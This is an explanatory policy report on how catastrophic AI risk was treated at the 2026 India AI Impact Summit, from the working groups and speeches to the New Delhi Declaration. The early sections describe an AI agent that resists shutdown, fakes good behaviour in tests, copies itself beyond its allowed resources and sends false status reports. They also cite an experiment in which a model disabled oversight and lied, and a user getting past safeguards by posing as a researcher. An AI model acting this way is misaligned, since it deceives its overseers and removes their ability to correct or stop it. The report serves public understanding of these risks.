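# Frontier and catastrophic AI risk at the 2026 India AI Impact Summit

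## What is catastrophic AI risk, and why was it expected at the New Delhi summit?

The India AI Impact Summit took place in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of international AI summits that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The British government called that first meeting to discuss the dangers that people might lose control of the most advanced AI systems and that someone might use them to cause mass harm. Together, these two dangers make up catastrophic risk. By the time the series reached India, its subject had widened to jobs, farming, public services, energy and access to computing power, and it was no longer clear how much attention the original two dangers would get.

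### Frontier AI and its two catastrophic risks

Both dangers arise from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and summarising contracts, while a narrow system does only one. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a short guide to the Bletchley meeting, defined frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because this definition depends on the technology of the day, a frontier model of 2023 was an ordinary one by 2026.

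Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The wording follows Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (the Report), the scientific assessment that governments asked for at Bletchley. The condition about regaining control excludes ordinary malfunctions, such as a chatbot that insults a customer, because operators can switch the system off. Bengio and colleagues also set aside a slower process, which they call passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they are no longer in control in practice.

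On their account, the outcome requires three conditions together: systems that can undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. For example, a company might train an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and reward it for keeping a cloud-computing service online. The reward doesn't fully capture what the company wants, and the agent learns to prevent every interruption, including its own shutdown. It behaves perfectly in tests before release because it can tell a test from real use. The company then gives it permission to run code, open accounts and rent servers. The agent copies itself to machines that the company does not own, sends the staff false status reports, and keeps running after they believe they have turned it off. By then, hospitals and banks depend on the service, and nobody knows where all the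 copies are.

Researchers had seen parts of this in laboratories before the summit. In one experiment, they told a model to reach a goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time could not do all of it, because agents still failed at long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud providers require. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect the problem early.

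In severe misuse, a person uses an AI system to help cause mass harm, mainly through biological or chemical weapons or large cyberattacks. The system does not need to act independently. For example, someone with a grudge and a little undergraduate biology might want to produce a dangerous pathogen. Much of the relevant information is already public, but he cannot judge which parts matter, and his attempts fail for reasons an experienced technician would spot at once. He gets around the safeguards of a general-purpose AI system by claiming to do legitimate research. The system then sorts the literature for him and helps him troubleshoot his experiments over live video. This gives him some of the practical know-how that people normally gain only through years of laboratory work.

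It is still unclear how realistic this is. Bengio and colleagues found evidence that AI systems can supply such help, but they also report that some experts argue equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures would still stop most novices. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help a novice.

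### What else goes by the name of AI safety

The phrase "AI safety" covers far more than these two risks. In 2023 the UK government acknowledged that the term had no universally agreed definition, and defined it very broadly as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic, to anyone from a single person to the whole world. By this definition, a deepfake (a fabricated image, recording or video of a real person), a hiring tool that marks down women, and a firm that replaces its call centre with chatbots are all safety problems.

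These present harms differ from catastrophic risk in two ways that matter for a summit. First, people can already observe many of them and, with effort, count them, while concern about loss of control rests largely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Second, they need different remedies, since an audit for gender bias doesn't show whether a model can help someone build a weapon. These differences don't make present harms less important, and people whose faces appear in fabricated pornographic videos have already been harmed.

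The distinction between catastrophic risk and other AI harms is not always clear. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, but an attack counts as severe misuse only when it threatens mass harm. The Report also covers harms that are not catastrophic. It narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" for 2026 and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but kept chapters on AI-generated fraud and the labour market.

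Even a source that uses the word "catastrophic" may not be discussing catastrophic AI risk. Before the summit, Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued that safety should be part of all the summit's themes. She gave the example of an AI farming adviser, whose confidently wrong forecast could do a smallholder serious and even catastrophic harm. Her concern about farmers is reasonable, but a ruined harvest belongs with the present harms because it results from an unreliable system.

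### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak's British government deliberately kept the scope of the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, narrow. It focused on misuse and loss of control, and left misinformation, bias and mass automation to bodies that already dealt with them, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. It planned for about 100 participants. Loss of control had its own roundtable, summarised by the roundtable's chair (UK government, 2023). According to the summit chair's statement from the UK government, participants regarded misuse, loss of control and possible leaps in capability as "particularly pressing", though they also discussed wider effects on society.

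South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to secure commitments from AI companies. Frontier developers made a set of safety pledges there, called the Seoul Commitments. *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026) covers the four summits in turn. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and attended all four, says the companies agreed partly out of self-interest, since people adopt a technology faster when they trust it.

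The third host, France, chose the title AI Action Summit and turned to investment and adoption. India co-chaired the meeting, held in Paris in February 2025. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) counts more than 100 states in Paris, up from 28 at Bletchley. Cuéllar calls the change in focus "a predictable and reasonable direction" and thinks it reflects a European wish to be known for something other than regulation. By contrast, *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, a preview by the AI policy news outlet Transformer, argues that President Emmanuel Macron jettisoned the safety focus while AI went on developing rapidly.

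At the Paris meeting, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that India would host the next one. India called it the AI Impact Summit, and its stated purpose was to move from political statements to measurable results, above all for developing countries.

After the Paris summit, catastrophic risk was not certain to return to the agenda, but there were reasons to expect it. The Report came out on 3 February 2026, and Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote in a foreword that the summit would showcase it. In another foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, described India as having "a key role in shaping global AI safety efforts". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were due to attend. Transformer noted that, shortly before the summit, OpenAI and Anthropic had warned that they could no longer rule out serious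 risks from their latest models. On the opening day, Diplomatic Courier (2026) reported a spike in public concern, which a widely read post on X had helped cause.

Abhishek Singh, chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission and one of the lead organisers, told Transformer that the safety and security of frontier models "remain on the table". He also said in the interview that the conversation had moved on from Bletchley and that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". That is weaker evidence against catastrophic risk than it seems, because Bengio and colleagues associate loss of control with future systems and would also have predicted two years without it.

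A better reason to expect little was that governments wanted different things. Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country far from the frontier. Most developing countries worried more about getting access to the technology. Velasco and her co-authors had proposed splitting the work, so that a small group of leading states and companies would handle the safety of advanced AI and a broad forum would handle its public uses. Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, faulted the safety field itself, saying that mainstream discussions of AI safety had not adequately included the expertise and circumstances of the Global South.

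### How India built the summit

Official pages give two sets of dates for the summit. IndiaAI's *About the Summit* lists 19–20 February, the days for political leaders. *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government backgrounder from the Press Information Bureau, lists 16–20 February, the whole week at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre.

Most of that week was open to a far wider public than the earlier summits. A trade exhibition opened on the Monday, with panels alongside it. The prime minister's office announced more than 300 pavilions and over 600 startups for the exhibition in PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Expo 2026 on 16th February*. IndiaAI's tentative *Agenda* set aside Tuesday for collections of case studies on AI in fields such as health and agriculture, and Wednesday for a research symposium and industry sessions. Cuéllar puts the total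 attendance at half a million and recalls conversations on the floor about crop yields, public services and jobs.

Modi was to open the summit formally on Thursday 19 February, the leaders' day, followed by a plenary of national leaders and a roundtable of chief executives. The government expected more than 20 heads of state and government to attend. On Friday, the council of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, was to meet, and the leaders were to adopt their declaration.

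The summit had three themes, "People, Planet and Progress", which the organisers called sutras, a Sanskrit word for guiding principles. Seven working groups, or chakras, came under these themes, and over 100 countries took part in them, according to the Press Information Bureau.

| Working group | Focus |
|---|---|
| Human Capital | Skills, and support for workers whose jobs change |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI that represents and serves diverse communities |
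| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards |
| Science | AI in research, and scientific collaboration |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | AI that uses fewer resources and supports climate resilience |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Fairer access to the basic resources for building AI |
| AI for Economic Development & Social Good | Productivity, innovation and inclusive development |

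One of the seven groups had safety in its name because India wanted to speak for developing countries, which had played little part in setting the terms of the earlier summits. ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, identified two objectives in the Modi government's agenda: to direct cooperation on AI towards social and economic results, and to keep developing countries from becoming passive recipients of rules written by others. It concluded that India framed AI more as a catalyst for development than as a frontier risk. The organisers also focused on present harms. IndiaAI's *Background Note* named three challenges that demanded urgent attention: disruption of employment, worsening bias and rising energy use.

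### Where to look for a risk

A background note is only one place to look, though, and judging the visibility of catastrophic risk by any single source would be misleading. For example, a declaration might omit loss of control even though the head of a company warned of it from the main stage the day before and a hundred researchers spent an afternoon on it in a hotel across town. Someone who read only the declaration would conclude that the summit ignored the subject, while someone who was only at the hotel would think it was the main topic.

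The official programme is the obvious place to start because it records what the host gave time and rooms to, and it can be compared with the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control. The texts that governments endorse show what a large number of states could agree on. If a text omits a topic, a delegation may have objected to it or nobody may have raised it, and the finished text rarely shows which.

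The Report differs from both because its writers had full discretion over its contents. The question is how prominently the summit presented it, and to whom. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced systems, do technical work that the press can easily miss, so a lack of headlines about them proves little. The companies' chief executives attract more coverage than anyone, but they also have products to sell, so a pledge that outsiders can check counts for more than a warning in a speech. At side events, the meetings that outside organisations hold during summit week, the guest list matters as much as the topic, because the presence of a few ministers is stronger evidence of political attention than a room full of safety researchers.

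In all of these places, whether a discussion is about catastrophic risk depends on its content, not its label. A panel on "trusted AI" that covers only biased lending software is about present harms, while an infrastructure session that covers AI-assisted attacks on a national power grid is about severe misuse, even if no one mentions "safety".

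## Where did catastrophic risk stand in the official programme?

The Indian organisers kept safety in the official programme but did not make it the focus. In the week before the opening, Abhishek Singh told Transformer that the summit had three main goals. Countries would discuss how AI could empower people and promote innovation, India would present itself as a supplier of AI services to the world, and the summit would promote wider access to computing power, datasets and algorithms, especially for developing countries. Safety was not one of the three, but Singh stressed that it was still on the agenda.

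Singh cited Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to each other, as evidence that advanced AI still carried risks, in the same interview in which he said the worst had not come true. That example is closer to loss of control than to deepfakes or biased lending, since it involves many agents acting with little supervision. But the request to frontier companies that he described was for data on how people use their models, which governments could use to plan training for workers.

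Other officials spoke of risk in general terms. AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to push global frameworks* reports that S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, pointed to unchecked concentration and misuse. Misuse can mean anything from a fabricated video to a biological weapon, and the transparent and adaptable governance frameworks he proposed would apply to either.

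During the summit, Singh argued more specifically that people already agreed on the need for safe and trusted AI, and that the hard part was developing technical tools and benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's summary of his session, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*. This is a fair description of many present harms. Hardly anyone defends a health chatbot that gives wrong answers in Tamil, but a health ministry lacks a way to measure the errors. Loss of control is different because experts still disagree about whether it can happen at all, and shared benchmarks would not settle what governments should do about it.

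### The Safe and Trusted AI working group

If any official part of the summit covered frontier risk, it was this group. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired it, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs. Its members were countries and international organisations, and no companies took part. Ravindran described its work four months after the summit in a Carnegie India podcast, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). He said the three chairs never disagreed about the focus of the group's products and shared the view that regulation should not hold back the spread of AI. By his account, then, frontier risk did not lose out in a dispute among the chairs.

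The group set out its interests at a public event in Chennai on 11 December 2025. The programme, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), has two topics: a "Repository for AI Safety" with datasets, benchmarks, tools and best practices, and how developing countries could put governance principles into practice. It mentions neither loss of control nor any form of severe misuse. Some of the provisional speakers worked on these subjects, including Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, and Patrick Keane of the UK's AI Security Institute. But the organisers had put them on a panel about why the Global South needed an "AI Safety Commons".

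Both planned products changed. The AI Safety Commons became the Trusted AI Commons. The second product changed more, and later. In the week before the opening, Transformer still reported that the group would deliver a "global governance framework for AI", with few details available. The group instead delivered a guidance note, and Ravindran is emphatic that it is neither a framework nor a policy document. The note sets out issues that a national AI policy should cover, including regulation, training and access to computing power. It also borrows from India's domestic guidelines, which Ravindran's committee had drafted and which rely partly on voluntary commitments and incident reporting. He thinks almost none of the countries that supported the note would have supported a prescriptive one.

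A list of issues for national policy is useful to a country that deploys AI built elsewhere. Its health ministry can require tests before a hospital uses a diagnostic system, and its regulator can collect reports when the system fails. But catastrophic risk depends heavily on decisions developers make before a model reaches that country, such as how to train it and whether to release it. Ravindran himself pointed out that two countries now control the most capable models. A guidance note for other countries, however good, has little influence over those decisions.

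IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists twelve documents from the summit, including the guidance note and the framework for the Trusted AI Commons. Only the title of the companies' New Delhi Commitments contains the word "frontier", and one other title concerns child safety. None of the titles mentions loss of control, weapons or cyberattacks, though titles are weak evidence of what the documents cover.

### What the Trusted AI Commons is for

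India promoted two easily confused "commons" at the summit. According to The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a global AI commons*, Abhishek Singh spoke before the opening of a "global AI commons", a collection of AI applications that other countries could copy. That project, the Global AI Impact Commons, belonged to the working group on economic development. The other, the Trusted AI Commons, is a collection of resources for testing AI systems and making them safer.

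*India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Centre for Public Policy Research (CPPR), a think tank in Kochi, gives the fullest outside account of the Commons' design. The Commons is to hold evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing instruments, methods for reducing bias, and frameworks for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Anyone may use these resources, but the designers intended them especially for countries with few of their own. India will host a small secretariat, an informal steering group will meet twice a year, and contributors will take part voluntarily. The arrangement doesn't oblige any government or company to use the tests.

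According to CPPR, UNICEF and 22 countries endorsed the Commons, including Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the UK. The podcast gives the same number of countries for the guidance note, so the same countries may have backed both documents. The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which recognises the Commons as voluntary and non-binding (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026), but did not separately endorse the Commons.

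Some of these resources could help address catastrophic risk. A red-teaming framework for extracting abusive language from a chatbot might also show whether it will give advice on growing a pathogen. But neither CPPR nor Ravindran mentions a test for loss of control or for weapons. CPPR's example of a real gain is a country such as Nigeria or Tanzania checking whether a government purchasing system is fair. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* likewise describes the working group's focus as wider access to governance tools.

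An open collection is also a poor place for the most sensitive tests. To check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers need difficult questions and correct answers, and publishing both would provide some of that help. Developers could also train their models on the published questions, which would make a good score mean little. Nidhi Singh, who hosted the podcast, said companies may not want to share safety research that could reveal vulnerabilities. Ravindran replied that AI companies already cooperate through MLCommons, an organisation that maintains shared benchmarks, and that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA had supported the idea of the Trusted AI Commons. But the MLCommons work he cited was on test suites for underrepresented languages, which companies can share at much less risk.

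The Commons is also short of money. Ravindran said in June that it had not received enough funding to develop its own tests, so it would start by collecting other people's work and making it easier to find. Tests for frontier risks will therefore appear there only if somebody else builds them and makes them freely available. Some could come through the OECD, which invited developers to submit open-source tools for AI safety, security and trustworthiness by 31 March 2026, with the UK's AI Security Institute among its partners, and said that selected tools would feed into the Commons. By June, the group had begun gathering resources, and Ravindran expected an announcement soon.

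Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, argues in *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* (Basu, 2026) that India chose a repository because such projects let it lead developing countries without taking positions that might damage its relations with any large power. He points to two earlier proposals of the same kind: a collection of digital public services that India launched during its G20 presidency and a portal for cooperation on cybersecurity at the United Nations. His explanation also fits the treatment of catastrophic risk, since a proposal to limit what American or Chinese companies may train would have offended at least one government that India wanted at the summit, while a benchmark for Tamil speech offends nobody.

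Ravindran gives a different reason, that the Global South had more to gain from AI and so needed a different starting point. He said it would be wrong to start the conversation with a "0.0001 percent existential risk" where AI could improve basic health care and education for very large numbers of people. He gave no source for the figure, which is one chance in a million, and may have meant it as a joke. If the true risk were anywhere near that low, few health ministers would need to spend much time on it.

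He also argued that countries should encourage deployment and work out the necessary safeguards as it happens. This works for harms that people can notice and correct, such as bad forecasts from an AI farming adviser, but it works badly for loss of control, where recovery may be impossible, and for severe misuse, which can reach countries that never adopted the system responsible. For example, a pathogen developed with help from an American model could kill people in a country that has hardly any AI.

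Ravindran took some frontier risks seriously. By June, models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on their own. He called this alarming if countries were complacent, but useful to defenders who acted quickly, and he worried that India depended on foreign models for that defence. But when asked which risk deserved more attention, he chose emotional dependence on AI. He also named "existential risk" as one of the two most overused terms in AI safety.

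### How many sessions were about safety?

Critics said after the summit that it had sidelined safety. Ravindran responded that, by his estimate, more than 60 percent of the events and discussions focused on issues such as access, safety and cross-border collaboration. The written introduction to the podcast repeats the figure but lists the topics as "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration". Omitting access makes the figure sound much more like a measure of safety than Ravindran's wording does.

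Neither version measures how often people discussed catastrophic risk. On 20 February, for example, the Dutch government and the OECD held a session at the Bharat Mandapam on AI for inclusive and resilient food systems. It could count towards the 60 percent as international collaboration, and perhaps as access too, even if nobody there mentioned frontier models.

Counting titles with "safety" in them would not help either, because the word can refer to work on present harms. Abhishek Singh spoke at the launch of a research network with "AI Safety" in its name. Digital Watch lists the network's five main projects as multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for government purchasing, evaluation methods and the assessment of health information systems. These are worthwhile projects on present harms, though the evaluation methods might have wider uses. Ashley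 Casovan of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, had a similar impression of the summit as a whole. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, she names adoption, the labour market and uses in particular sectors as key topics, and notes a greater emphasis on cooperation and shared tools.

Some official meetings also produced only a short written record. The council of the Global Partnership on AI discussed its future work, and OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026) lists continued analysis of AI agents among the key projects, along with data on computing capacity and a contribution to the Trusted AI Commons. Agents matter a great deal for loss of control, but the item on them mentions no particular danger.

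### What leaders said from the main stage

The speeches of 19 and 20 February reached a larger audience than any working group. The table lists the dangers that five speakers raised and each speaker's main message.

| Speaker | Danger or risk raised | Main message |
|---|---|---|
| Narendra Modi, prime minister of India | Deepfakes, fabricated content, threats to children | AI as a common good, open to developing countries |
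| Ashwini Vaishnaw, Indian IT minister | Unspecified risks that need "collective solutions" | Use at scale and access for all |
| António Guterres, UN secretary-general | Control by a few countries and billionaires; replacement of workers | A $3 billion fund and a scientific panel |
| Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the UN's telecommunications agency | Countries and communities that AI does not reach | Access for everyone |
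| Michael Kratsios, White House technology adviser | "Speculative risks", which he did not want policy to focus on | National sovereignty and American technology |

Modi organised his speech around the acronym MANAV, a Hindi word for "human". According to the official summary, its letters stand for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate AI (narendramodi.in, *PM Modi outlines the M.A.N.A.V. vision for AI*, 2026). He was most specific about fabricated content. In posts about the speech, he wrote that deepfakes were "destabilizing open societies" and called for watermarks and clear standards for identifying sources (reproduced in PMIndia, *PM shares the glimpses of inauguration of AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

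Two phrases in accounts of Modi's speech concern the purposes that people should give AI, though they could pass for warnings about loss of control. Business Today's *PM Modi presents MANAV Vision at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI becomes a disruption if it is "directionless". The Press Information Bureau (2026) summarised his approach as treating AI as an extension of human aspirations, ethics and dignity, rather than as an autonomous force. Neither phrase addresses whether a capable system might pursue something else despite its developers' efforts.

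Vaishnaw's wording at the opening could cover any risk. He wanted "human safety and dignity" at the heart of AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. Two weeks earlier, he had written about India's role in global AI safety in his foreword to the Report, whose readers would have known what kind of safety he meant, but delegates at the opening did not have that context.

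Guterres was concerned mainly with who holds power over AI. The future of AI cannot be "left to the whims of a few billionaires", he said in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, where he also announced the appointment of a 40-member scientific panel on AI. He called for a $3 billion fund, which UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) describes as a way to help developing countries get better access to the technology. He also spoke about jobs, and New India Abroad's *AI must not replace human potential, but augment it* (2026) reports that he called for action on social, economic and ecological problems. Concentrated power over AI is a serious political problem, but it differs from loss of control, since a billionaire who directs a powerful system for his own ends still controls it.

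Bogdan-Martin addressed the leaders at their working lunch on the Thursday. In *Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit* (Bogdan-Martin, 2026), she judged success by whether AI would reach every country and every local community.

### The American case against a focus on safety

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the American delegation, argued that safety should have a smaller place in AI policy. He spoke on Friday 20 February, according to *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), an AFP report in the Daily Tribune. The White House published the full text as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

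Kratsios began by recalling that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity at the Paris summit. He welcomed the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but suspected that it was mostly cosmetic. He thought too many international forums, including the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, still had "a general atmosphere of fear".

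He countered that fear by arguing that policy focused on safety and speculative risks makes markets less competitive, protects dominant companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. Such policy, he said, also gives officials an excuse to centralise power, making it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". He cited nuclear power as a warning, which he thought people had abandoned for decades despite its promise. He concluded that each country should govern AI according to its own needs, and repeated his government's position: "We totally reject global governance of AI."

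Kratsios did not mention loss of control, biological or chemical weapons, or large cyberattacks in his speech. He complained of "risk-focused obsessions" and gave climate and equity as examples. The only severe danger he warned of was tyranny by governments acting in the name of safety.

Kratsios's economic point has some force. Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies than on large ones, and countries with little AI of their own have reason to distrust rules written elsewhere. But the Seoul safety pledges applied to frontier developers, so a start-up in Nairobi that builds a crop-advice tool on someone else's model had no duties under them. More importantly, the cost of a precaution is not evidence about whether the danger is real. Kratsios called the risks speculative but gave no further argument.

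Nuclear power is also an awkward comparison for him, because it supports his warning about fear better than his rejection of global rules. Public fear did hold the industry back in several countries. But governments that import reactors commonly accept international inspections, because some of the same materials can be used in bombs, and those inspections allowed other countries to buy reactors without alarming their neighbours.

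Kratsios supported some regulation, saying that rules and other policies to protect the public were necessary to earn its trust. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* also highlights this passage. He wanted American law to protect children, intellectual property and workers, and to prevent censorship. He also announced an initiative for industry-led standards for secure AI agents. This was probably the part of his speech most relevant in practice to loss of control, because good standards could limit what an agent may do and make its actions easier to trace. He presented the initiative as a way to give the public confidence in a new technology.

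AFP noted that Kratsios made these remarks before an expected statement from the leaders. The United States then endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, although it had refused to join the Paris statement a year earlier. Kratsios had objected to centralised control and to international efforts that sacrificed national self-determination. The declaration required neither, since it was voluntary and promised to respect national sovereignty.

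## What did the summit's declaration say about catastrophic risk?

The New Delhi Declaration does not mention catastrophic risk. It does not refer to loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks or mass harm, and it does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". India published it on 21 February 2026, the day after the summit closed. Roughly 100 of its approximately 890 words concern the security of AI.

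### The passage on secure AI

In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, those hundred words come under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". The working group on the same subject was called Safe and Trusted AI, so somebody replaced "safe" with "secure". The change may be stylistic, but specialists often distinguish the two words. Security usually means protection against people who attack or abuse a system, while safety also covers harm a system does without an attacker, as in most accounts of loss of control. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, which became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments probably found "secure" easier to accept.

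In the first of the passage's three sentences, the signatories call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". They give these as their reasons for wanting secure AI and do not name any harm that security would prevent.

The second sentence contains almost all of the substance. It opens with a remark that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", without explaining what these aspects are. The signatories then recognise the importance of four things:

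- **Security in AI systems.** This normally means keeping attackers out, for example by stopping thieves from copying a model. It has some bearing on severe misuse, because a thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen model.
- **Industry-led voluntary measures.** The signatories do not specify which measures or which companies, or what should happen if a company abandons them.
- **Technical solutions.** These could be anything from a watermark on a fabricated video to a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents.
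- **Appropriate policy frameworks.** The frameworks should enable innovation and promote the public interest throughout an AI system's life. Each government decides what is appropriate, so the EU can point to its AI Act and another country can point to having no AI law at all.

The declaration does not require any government to test models, collect incident reports or ask anything of developers. Where it recognises that something is important, it does not commit governments to doing it. The closest it comes to a promise is in the preamble, where the signatories undertake to "foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, while respecting national sovereignty.

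The third sentence covers the Trusted AI Commons and the guidance note. The signatories "recognize" the Commons, which is slightly more favorable than the "take note of" that they use for most of the summit's other initiatives. By diplomatic convention, that phrase implies neither approval nor disapproval. But they also call the Commons voluntary, a word that appears ten times in the declaration.

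The declaration's reference to industry is vaguer than those at earlier summits. In Seoul, the leaders noted the companies' safety commitments by name and recognised that frontier developers had a particular responsibility. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention any pledge, not even the New Delhi Commitments, which companies announced on 19 February. Timing is enough to explain that last omission. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft, dated 10 February, that already has the security passage word for word. The 13 February version in the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) has the same passage. The wording was therefore in place at least nine days before the leaders met, and it did not change in New Delhi.

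On a more generous reading, "potential security aspects" includes AI-assisted work on biological weapons. The phrase is so broad that an official could cite it to request money for testing for that risk or for better passwords on a government chatbot. Loss of control is harder to include, unless "security" means protection against the AI system itself.

### Did the governments warn of new pathogens?

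Press coverage could easily have led readers to think that the signatories had discussed a catastrophic risk. An AFP report in Free Malaysia Today (2026) said the declaration struck "a cautious tone on AI safety risks" and listed examples ranging from misinformation and surveillance to "fears of the creation of devastating new pathogens". It then quoted the declaration's sentence about "potential security aspects" in support.

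The declaration does not mention pathogens, misinformation or surveillance. The whole list is AFP's own description of what people worry about. This is clearer in the version published by eNCA (2026), a South African news channel, where the sentence begins with the safety risks, gives the examples between dashes, and then turns to the declaration's cautious tone.

AFP's use of "cautious" was not necessarily a mistake, since the word can mean either worried or guarded. AFP probably meant that governments had been guarded on a subject that includes pathogens, which is accurate. Readers of the Malaysian version, though, would naturally take the word to mean worried and conclude that 86 countries had expressed concern about engineered diseases. Anyone who cites the report as evidence that the summit addressed biological misuse is relying on AFP's background information.

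### Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi compared

The earlier summits also produced non-binding texts, so comparing them shows whether documents of this kind normally omit catastrophic risk. The first is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). At Seoul, leaders agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), and the next day ministers agreed a longer statement, which is reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024). The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement.

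| Text | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control | Biological or cyber misuse | Testing before release | Follow-up on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Yes, "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Yes, as "issues of control" | Yes, in biotechnology and cybersecurity | Safety testing, but no stage given | Shared research, risk-based policies, more safety summits |
| Seoul, leaders, 2024 | No | No | No | No | Cooperation between AI safety institutes |
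| Seoul, ministers, 2024 | Yes, as "severe risks" | Yes, as evading human oversight | Yes, chemical and biological weapons | External evaluations, but no stage given | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
| Paris, 2025 | No | No | No | No | Work on information integrity and transparency |
| New Delhi, 2026 | No | No | No | No | None |

None of the five texts asks developers to test a model before releasing it. At Bletchley, governments said that frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility to ensure safety, including through testing, but did not say when they should test. Even the most safety-minded document of the series therefore let companies decide whether their own models were fit to release.

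The Seoul ministers' statement is the most specific of the five, and it shows that governments were still concerned about catastrophic risk in May 2024, although the leaders' declaration from the same summit could suggest otherwise. Ministers recognised that a frontier model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing or using chemical or biological weapons. They also described models that might escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying and adapting themselves without permission, which is close to the Report's account of loss of control. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

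The Paris statement contains no thresholds and names none of these dangers. Critics objected before the meeting, when Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) published a draft. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, complained that the draft had "absolutely nothing" on the global security risks of superintelligent AI. Catastrophic risk had dropped out of the summit texts a year before New Delhi, though India co-chaired the Paris summit and shares some of the responsibility.

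In New Delhi, governments removed most of what they had kept in the Paris statement. In Paris, they had commended Bletchley and Seoul for their part in cooperation on AI safety, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity. The New Delhi Declaration contains none of this and refers only to unnamed "existing international and other initiatives". This does not cancel the earlier pledges, since nobody withdrew from them, but a government that joined the process in 2026 would not learn of them from the declaration.

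One phrase from the 2023 Bletchley Declaration reappears in altered form. Directly after its sentence about catastrophic harm, the Bletchley Declaration called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them" "especially urgent". The 2026 declaration says it "remains important" to deepen understanding of "the potential security aspects". It refers to aspects rather than risks, omits the actions, and no longer calls the work urgent. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because diplomats often use the phrase "deepening our understanding". But the word "remains" suggests that the drafters had an earlier statement in mind, most likely Bletchley's.

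The New Delhi Declaration is about AI's benefits and how to spread them, and it leaves out nearly every kind of harm. It does not mention bias, privacy, deepfakes or human rights, so a focus on present harms does not explain the omission of catastrophic risk. Of the three challenges that the organisers' background note called urgent, only energy use appears as a problem, in a line about AI's growing demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources. The declaration discusses jobs in terms of the need for new skills.

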